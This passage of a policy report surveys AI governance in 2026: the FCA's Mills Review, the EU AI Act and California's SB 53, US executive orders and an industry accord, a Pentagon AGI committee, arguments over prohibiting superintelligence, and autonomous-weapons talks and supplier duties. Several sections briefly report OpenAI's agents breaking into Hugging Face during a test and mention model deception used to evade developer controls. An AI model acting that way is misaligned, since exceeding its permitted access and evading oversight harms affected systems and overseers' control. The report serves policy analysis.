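| Prepare emergency powers | Decide who may restrict a system and who approves a restart | Weeks to plan, years if the law has to change |
| Coordinate abroad | Agree on tests, warnings and limits with other countries | Years |

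New laws and international agreements take longest. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules for advanced models until August 2026. The original proposal did not cover such models, so lawmakers had to add those rules after ChatGPT came out. California's governor vetoed the state's first bill on frontier models, and a later version took effect just under two years after the first was introduced.

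Regulators and governments with emergency powers also need a plan for using them, because an order can affect more people than it names, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models did.

### The Mills Review

The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, has done much of its planning in public. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, how AI could change financial services for consumers by 2030 and beyond. He took comments from 26 January to 24 February 2026 and published his findings on 6 July, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

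Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, drew on 140 written submissions. Developers released more than 20 frontier models while he was working on it. He organised the review around how much a person still does, using a spectrum with five levels:

| Level | The person's role | Example: moving savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Asks AI to explain an account |
| 2 | Collaborator | Compares accounts together with AI |
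| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences while AI draws up a plan for switching |
| 4 | Approver | Approves a transfer that AI has prepared |
| 5 | Observer | Checks the record after AI has moved the money within agreed limits |

Mills thinks existing rules work well up to level 3 but less well at levels 4 and 5. For example, British rules make named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm, and those managers may have to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure. That is harder to show when an agent acts continuously and runs on another company's model, which that company can change.

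The spectrum is useful for planning because it does not depend on a forecast. A less capable agent that moves money at level 5 can do more damage than a highly capable one that only explains accounts.

Mills calls AGI a "disruptive uncertainty". He wants firms and regulators to prepare now, though he gives no date for its arrival and does not assume it will come by 2030. He also argues that AI could cause trouble well before AGI, because even partly automated AI research might leave regulators less time to adapt.

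None of Mills's seven recommendations is specifically about AGI. He wants the FCA to keep its rules adaptable and monitor how far firms move along the spectrum. That is sensible for a financial regulator, which cannot control how developers train their models. However, Mills expects some rules to need changing as systems move beyond level 4, and he does not say what threshold should trigger those changes, who should be responsible for them or when they should be made.

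The FCA could, for instance, require a named director to propose rule changes within six months if 10% of firms reported agents moving customers' money at level 5. It would need figures more often than it gets them now, since its last two AI surveys with the Bank of England came out in 2024 and 2026. Mills cites research in which the length of software task that leading models could complete in about half of attempts rose from four minutes to 12 hours in under two years.

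### Fraud, bias and agents that fail together

Mills worries about fraud and bias, which AI already makes worse, and about correlated failures, in which many firms' systems fail together because they share a model or a supplier. He proposes looking for all three with tools that combine data from many firms.

In a made-up example of why combining data helps, 50 lenders use the same model, and each turns down about 200 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic minority every month. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 13, so if an update to the model causes ten extra refusals at each lender, no single lender is likely to notice. Across all 50, the update causes 500 extra refusals, while chance would typically account for only about 90, so the FCA could see that something had changed. The same method could reveal that agents at different banks had started making the same mistake with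 payments.

Checking who or what is giving an instruction would also help with both present and later harms. The FCA reported that, in research for the review, a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million British adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts on its own within set goals. Suppose a million of them use agents built on one model, and the model wrongly rates a sound bank as unsafe. If each agent moves £5,000, the bank loses £5bn of deposits in a morning. A bank that can recognise payments made by agents could hold them briefly while it investigates. It could use the same check today to stop a criminal's agent from emptying an account.

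The FCA's monitoring tool may miss the same errors as the banks' agents if it runs on the same model. Mills wants the FCA's own AI to go no further than level 4, so that people still make the important decisions. Payment data also would not reveal that a developer had lost control of a model it had not yet released.

### What the FCA has done since July

In October the FCA announced that it was putting six of the seven recommendations into practice immediately, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The Paypers and Legal 500 reported further details:

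| Mills's recommendation | The FCA's response by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review whether its powers cover general chatbots that people use for financial decisions | Asked AI providers for clear disclaimers, and is not seeking new powers yet |
| Coordinate with other regulators, including on AI incidents | Issued a joint statement with other British regulators on personal AI agents |
| Monitor the move to autonomous AI and clarify the rules | Published examples of good and poor practice |
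| Expand its AI Lab, where firms test systems | Applications to the lab and its test environment rose by about 50% in a year |
| Set standards for agents' identity, authority and liability | Plans a framework with firms, other regulators and frontier developers |
| Use AI in its own supervision | Building tools to oversee 60,000 firms that join its anti-money-laundering remit in 2028 |
| Create a free public AI service for financial guidance | Chose to build on existing work that helps investors spot scams |

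The most useful step for long-term risk may be the FCA's confirmation that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Regulators can learn from near-misses what might go wrong while there is still time to prevent it. They would want to hear about events like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Other steps are weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the good-practice examples create no new requirements. Only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse if they act on bad financial advice from a general chatbot. Disclaimers could raise that figure, but they would not help consumers recover their losses.

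The FCA has been firmer about AI agents that take actions. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reported that even companies that call themselves technology providers may need authorisation if their agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. The FCA also asked banks to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and how to tell what the customer has allowed it to do.

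Widening the FCA's legal powers is the slowest task and has barely begun. Mills recommended a review of the FCA's legal remit within three to six months, or by early January 2027, and eventually a request for wider powers. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that he wanted to use existing powers fully first. He thought the remit might eventually have to change, but saw that as a question for Parliament and society.

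This is a reasonable way to avoid legislating too early, but if the FCA asked for new powers in 2028 and they took three years, they would arrive in 2031, after Mills's 2030 horizon. The FCA could draft the request now and decide later whether to send it.

### Legal duties on advanced models

The FCA supervises firms that use AI. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 put duties directly on developers:

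| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission adds | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents | Publish details of each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500m must also publish and follow a safety framework |
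| Start date | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones. The Commission could enforce the duties from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No |

The EU's penalties are much larger. For a company with $50bn of revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5bn, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Both laws select models by training compute, a measure that already misses some of the ways developers make models more capable.

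The delays in Europe mainly concern other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those rules deal mostly with present harms, while the dates for the duties on advanced models did not change. The Commission said the technical standards firms needed were late, so the delay is not clear evidence for the distraction claim.

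SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if the model uses it to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident might not qualify. California could also ask for reports of near-misses, as the FCA does.

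### The US government's order and accord

The US government has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump credited America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Tech Policy Press reported that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing and that the final version cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had refused to sign a draft in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

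On 29 September he signed another order, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term applies whether or not a system exceeds human abilities. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the order binds only the executive branch, so existing laws still use the old term. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition for Congress to consider. In the meantime, an American government plan for "super intelligence" could concern either superintelligence or an ordinary chatbot, so readers should check which.

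The same day, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems "in unintended ways";
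- give an internal team the power to check those controls and fix problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Independent audits would still be better than companies assessing themselves. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

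The accord also includes no duty to stop, so none of its four commitments would have required OpenAI to halt its hacking test after the 27 June alert.

On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due around 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, said it was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself. Such verification would go further than the AI Responsibility Accord.

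### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has given the Pentagon a more specific job. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the part of the 2026 defence act that required the secretary of defence to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI;
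- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and study how adversaries might pursue it;
- plan how people could override advanced AI through technical or other controls;
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure all this would need.

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the group, and its members include the Pentagon's chief financial officer. People this senior could turn a plan into orders and budgets, which the participants in Canada's AGI exercise could not. But they have many other responsibilities, and the law requires them to meet only once every three months.

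The law does not require the Pentagon to announce that the committee exists, name everyone on it or publish minutes, so outsiders may have to wait for its report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, to judge whether it has done its work. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. If nothing appears, Congress should ask when the committee first met and who attended.

The requirement expires on 31 December 2027, before Demis Hassabis expects AGI. Congress will have only 11 months after the report to decide whether to extend the requirement, so it should settle now who would take over the committee's forecasts and plans for human control.

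### Talks with China

The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

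A channel for incidents could be valuable even if the two governments agree on little else. Tracing the July break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents took days. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, China might have spent those days believing the United States had attacked it. To be useful, the channel needs people on duty at both ends and a way to reach developers quickly.

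### Whether to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners think preparation is not enough. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues, proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. The Future of Life Institute's petition would allow it only with broad scientific agreement and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, and he wants Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

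Their main argument is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that a failure might be permanent. If both claims are true, waiting for an accident before acting makes no sense. But a prohibition has to cover something inspectors can detect. Nobody can test for superintelligence before somebody builds it, so the law would have to restrict things that might lead to it, such as very large training runs or AI that automates AI research. Those limits would be hard to set, because strict ones could stop useful work and loose ones might not prevent the danger.

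Others want restrictions only if particular dangers appear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government define in advance a threshold at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want work to start now on transparency, government expertise and defences that would be worth having even if no company ever crossed the threshold.

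This is easier to justify while the danger is uncertain, but it works only if somebody notices the threshold in time, is willing to act, and has a response already prepared. OpenAI largely lacked such a response for Astra. Fist and colleagues themselves are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

The two approaches are more similar than they sound, because the Future of Life Institute would lift its prohibition if its conditions were met. They differ mainly over whether a developer must stop when the evidence is unclear, as it was with Astra in August. A developer would have had to stop then if it had to prove its model safe, but not if others had to prove it dangerous.

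The Trump administration objects that restraint would help China. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", and Kupor argued that adversaries would keep advancing whatever America did. The objection is serious because a less careful rival could build superintelligence first, or use it to dominate other countries.

Whether it outweighs the case for slowing down depends on how much more dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the chance of disaster is 10% if America gets there first at full speed and 6% if it gets there first after slowing down. "Disaster" here includes both losing control and the winner's abuse of its power. America has a 90% chance of being first, which falls to 60% if it slows down alone. The last two columns show the overall chance of disaster for two estimates of the danger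 if China is first:

| | America's chance of being first | China's risk is 12% | China's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 90% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| America slows down alone | 60% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Both slow down | 90% | 6.6% | 7.4% |

With these figures, America should slow down alone unless the risk from a Chinese lead is above 18%. Someone who fears Chinese dominance more than loss of control could easily put that risk higher, and would then be right to oppose a unilateral slowdown. But slowing down together is the best result in both columns, even if we pessimistically assume that it makes a Chinese project no safer. America would also lose much less of its lead from a short delay than the example assumes.

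The administration's argument is therefore much stronger against acting alone than against an agreement, and it hardly applies to incident reporting, audits or better-trained officials, which need not slow research much. The difficulty with an agreement is checking that the other side keeps to it. Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology that would let countries verify each other's AI work without trusting each other. An international prohibition would need this technology as much as a more limited deal would, so governments can fund it before choosing between them.

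## Autonomous weapons: what governments have and have not agreed

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, nine years before the Bletchley Park summit on frontier AI. They still have not agreed on a treaty, and the current round of talks runs until 2028.

### Degrees of autonomy

The US military classifies weapons by who chooses the target, however advanced the software is. Its rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the popular phrases about a human and "the loop":

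| Degree | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | Chooses the target, which the weapon then tracks and hits | The Javelin missile, which guides itself to a tank that a soldier has locked on to |
| Supervised ("on the loop") | Watches the weapon and can stop it | The Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode |
| Fully autonomous ("out of the loop") | Activates the weapon, which then finds its own targets | Britain's original Brimstone missile, when set to search an area for armoured vehicles |

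The directive classes both supervised and fully autonomous weapons as autonomous, because both can attack targets that no person selected. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the specific targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot picked is semi-autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if it were ordered to hit any truck it found on a certain road. The difference between the two may be a software setting that can't be seen from outside the drone.

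Armed forces do not have to use all the autonomy their weapons have. In Afghanistan, British rules of engagement required a person to choose the target, so pilots could not use the original Brimstone there until the manufacturer added laser guidance. But a person's involvement does not guarantee much control. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's human operators had little time to question the classification.

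Software that recommends targets can put people in a similar position. According to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which summarises a Washington Post report, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One team checking every target would have had less than 90 seconds for each, while ten teams splitting them would have had about 14 minutes. An officer could approve every strike in either case, but the quality of the approval would be very different. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover this software as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack.

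### What is known about their use

Air-defence systems that can fire on their own at incoming missiles have been in service for decades. The dispute is mainly about weapons that go looking for people or vehicles. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases but not widely, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The evidence differs between the wars that people mention most:

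- Ukraine: drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties by one estimate, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that figure includes drones that pilots steer remotely. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* reports that both sides rely increasingly on autonomous targeting. It does not say how many strikes, if any, hit targets that no person had chosen.
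- Sudan: Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, lists it among the conflicts where weapons with autonomous features have raised concern, but describes no particular attack.
- The Middle East: the United States used AI to find targets in Iran, and Israel has used AI extensively in Gaza. Neither fact shows that a weapon chose its own target. A Pentagon official said that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

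The best-known claim of autonomous weapons being used comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which said that Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had selected a person to attack.

It is difficult to confirm that a weapon chose its own target, because film of a drone strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program picked it. The weapon's records would show which, but the army holds them and can keep them secret. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often does not reveal how far people were involved in an individual attack. Manufacturers also have reason to exaggerate autonomy, and armies have reason to deny it. Public evidence does not clearly confirm a fully autonomous attack on people in Ukraine, Sudan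 or the Middle East, but given this secrecy, that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### The Geneva talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each type of weapon they agree to restrict, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a protocol.

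Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. By September 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but they had weakened the text to get there. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays the Washington Post's account, which cites three people familiar with the negotiations. In about 15 hours of closed talks, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that:

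- autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- users take ethical considerations into account;
- a person check certain targets identified by AI before an attack.

The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many as other countries. RTVI reports that amendments came too fast for small delegations to follow. The American and Russian governments did not reply to the Post's questions.

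The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and few states there opposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. In October, its disarmament committee called for such negotiations, with 163 states in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. The October vote put pressure on governments but did not oblige them to negotiate.

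The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and about 100 countries supported the proposal. Although it depends heavily on drones for its defence, Ukraine backed a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported, and the final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November.

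The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road". Nakamitsu has a point, because the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But they will need consensus again in 2028, and the compromise does not make it harder for the United States or Russia to refuse.

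The 163 states could instead negotiate their own treaty. Other governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had produced less than they wanted. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. According to Glavcom, Richard Lennane of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that global treaties change how armies behave, and gives landmines and chemical weapons as examples. But such treaties can also weaken. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

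### What a treaty might ban

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that directly target human beings. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting the others by the kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, keeping them away from civilians and requiring human supervision. Some invented examples show how this would work:

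| Weapon | ICRC's approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches a town for people carrying rifles | Ban | It targets people |
| Drone that keeps learning after launch, so its commander cannot say what it will attack | Ban | It is unpredictable |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Restrict | It attacks objects, and the crew can stop it |
| Missile that searches for tanks | Restrict | It attacks military vehicles, but could hit civilians if it searched too wide an area for too long |

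The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects makes more sense as a judgement about what a machine can recognise than about who would be killed, since the missile would also kill the people inside the tank. A tank is nearly always a military target, but a person with a rifle may be a farmer. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a camera may not detect that they are.

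Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, makes nearly the same distinction. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The conference's chairman, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, also expects the experts to work out which weapons to ban and which to permit under rules.

Checking compliance would be hard. A government can count another country's missiles from satellite photographs, but it cannot see whether a drone's software recognises tanks, people or both. Inspectors would need access to the software, or to records of how each weapon chose its targets, and few armies would willingly hand over either.

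### The case against new rules

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. That law requires armed forces, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

The American government also wants flexibility. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it wrote that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every situation. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act, while officers planning to bomb a building may have days. A rule strict enough for the bombing could leave the crew too little time to defend the ship. Autonomous weapons can also keep working when an enemy jams communications, and American officials have said that the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do.

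Another American paper from 2018 argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. This is the most appealing argument against a ban, and it may hold for particular weapons. But fewer mistakes per strike do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose four in every 100 strikes approved by people harm civilians, compared with two in every 100 autonomous strikes. If autonomy makes strikes so cheap and quick that an army launches 500 instead of 100, the number that harm civilians rises from four to ten.

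In response to the argument about existing law, the ICRC says armed forces will struggle to obey the rules protecting civilians if they cannot predict what a weapon will do. The law requires precautions but does not specify how predictable a weapon has to be. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch expects weak rules to lead to more civilian casualties and less accountability, according to Glavcom.

The flexibility argument does not explain all of the September deletions. Directive 3000.09 already requires American weapons to "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, which is close to the predictability requirement that American diplomats helped to remove. The Pentagon evidently considers such a standard workable. A better argument against a treaty is that the United States would be bound by it while Russia secretly broke it. That problem is serious as long as nobody can inspect the software,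 which is a reason to work on inspection during the next two years.

### What applies now

Until governments agree on something new, the laws of war and each country's own policy apply. Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each target. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has never had a clear definition, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. A new American weapon goes through these steps:

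1. Officials decide whether it needs a special review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials check the design. It must keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or break them off. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
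3. Before the military puts the weapon into use, three senior officials check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
4. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These safeguards are useful, but all the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

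The directive may soon change. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. As of late September, the 2023 version was still the latest one published. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

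A Senate committee has approved a draft law that would make the reviews a legal requirement. It would also require a way to stop each weapon, a record of how it selected targets, and a central log of failures and near-misses. These records would help people with access to them settle the disputes about what happened on the battlefield. But the draft relies on a Pentagon testing office whose proposed budget for the year was cut by two thirds, and the committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

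The military is preparing for more autonomy. Its targeting doctrine, revised without announcement in April, says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the forces' scattered work on drones and robots. Much of what it buys may be remotely piloted rather than autonomous. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and some of its planned powers over budgets and purchases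 may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If Congress does not pass that legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The memo sets a date for each step and makes somebody responsible for it, which the Geneva talks have not done.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported this but found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account stated only the general principle of human control.

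Even if both leaders accept Bessent's version, "involved" could mean choosing each target, watching a screen or ordering the launch. A fully autonomous weapon would satisfy the loosest reading, because somebody has to activate it. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but much clearer commitment that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could make the new understanding just as clear by writing down which decisions it covers and what the person has to do.

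### Why years of warning were not enough

The history of autonomous weapons suggests that early warning does not always lead to early action. Diplomats discussed the weapons for 12 years while armies bought the technology. The states that blocked binding rules understood the subject well, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Starting the talks in 2010 might have changed little if the same governments had been able to veto an agreement.

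Governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, so timing can still matter. In 1995 the same convention, under the same consensus rule, banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The comparison is imperfect because blinding lasers had only a narrow military use, while autonomy could improve almost any weapon. Someone who favours waiting could also argue that a treaty drafted in 2014 might have overlooked the targeting software that matters so much now. Leaving out detailed technical definitions would have reduced that risk, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have needed them.

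The laser ban took almost three years to come into force after governments agreed on it. At that pace, a protocol agreed in November 2028 would apply from about August 2031, and only to countries that had ratified it. By then, the Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for nearly four years. In terms of Mosca's rule, the protective measure would arrive long after the commitments it was meant to limit, and armies would have to modify or scrap weapons they had already bought.

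National policy was much faster. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the UN talks began, because it did not need another country's consent. A government that wants a treaty can also act alone now by adopting the ICRC's limits for its own forces while it negotiates. But it can drop those limits as easily as it adopted them, and the United States is already rewriting its own.

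## Autonomous weapons: what suppliers and AI companies have to decide

Governments may not have a treaty text on autonomous weapons until 2028, but their suppliers are signing contracts now. A contract can limit what a customer does with a product years before a treaty could. How much a supplier can achieve depends on what it sells:

| Supplier | What it can usually find out | Where it can set limits |
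|---|---|---|
| Arms maker | What the weapon does and who is buying it | The design, such as whether the weapon can attack without an operator |
| Maker of cameras or chips | Who bought the part, but often not who ended up with it | The contract with the weapon's maker, and any software on the part |
| AI company | Who has access, and sometimes what they ask the model to do | The terms of use, the model's training and where the model runs |
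| Investor | What the company discloses | Questions before buying shares, and votes afterwards |

### Finding out where the product goes

A component maker should start by asking what its product would do in a weapon. A battery affects how far a drone can fly, but a camera with recognition software might determine whom the drone attacks, so the camera maker has much more reason to question its customers.

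A supplier's products may be resold after the first sale. Investigators have found ordinary Western chips in Russian drones shot down over Ukraine. A chip maker cannot trace every chip, but it can require distributors to name the buyers of large orders, and it can stop supplying distributors that refuse.

An AI company should assume that armed forces will want its model. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

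### Setting limits and passing the legal review

Limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of an attack give a customer clearer rules to follow than a promise of "responsible use". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" to give operators time to think, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An auditor could check compliance in a weapon's records, but waiting five seconds doesn't guarantee that an operator has thought about the decision.

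The supplier's limits also matter to the customer's lawyers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

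The duty to review weapons falls on the state, and a state buying a weapon cannot rely solely on the seller's government having approved it. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09.

To review an autonomous weapon, reviewers need the supplier's test data, a list of known failures and the conditions in which the product is fit for use. Suppose a camera recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert area with 20 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it would pick out an average of 19 tanks and 0.5 civilian vehicles. Near a city with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the averages would be 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles. A drone that attacked everything the camera picked out might be lawful in the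 desert, but near the city it would hit more civilian vehicles than tanks.

The camera maker should therefore report both error rates, say how they change in snow, smoke or darkness, and advise against using the camera to select targets where civilian traffic is heavy. If a software update changes what the camera recognises, the maker should supply new test results, because the state may need to repeat its review.

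Suppliers should not count on the customer to discover problems they don't disclose. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January strategy memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress has told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, but it is not due until June 2027. The required assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with 40 users could be exempt.

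### What OpenAI and Google accepted

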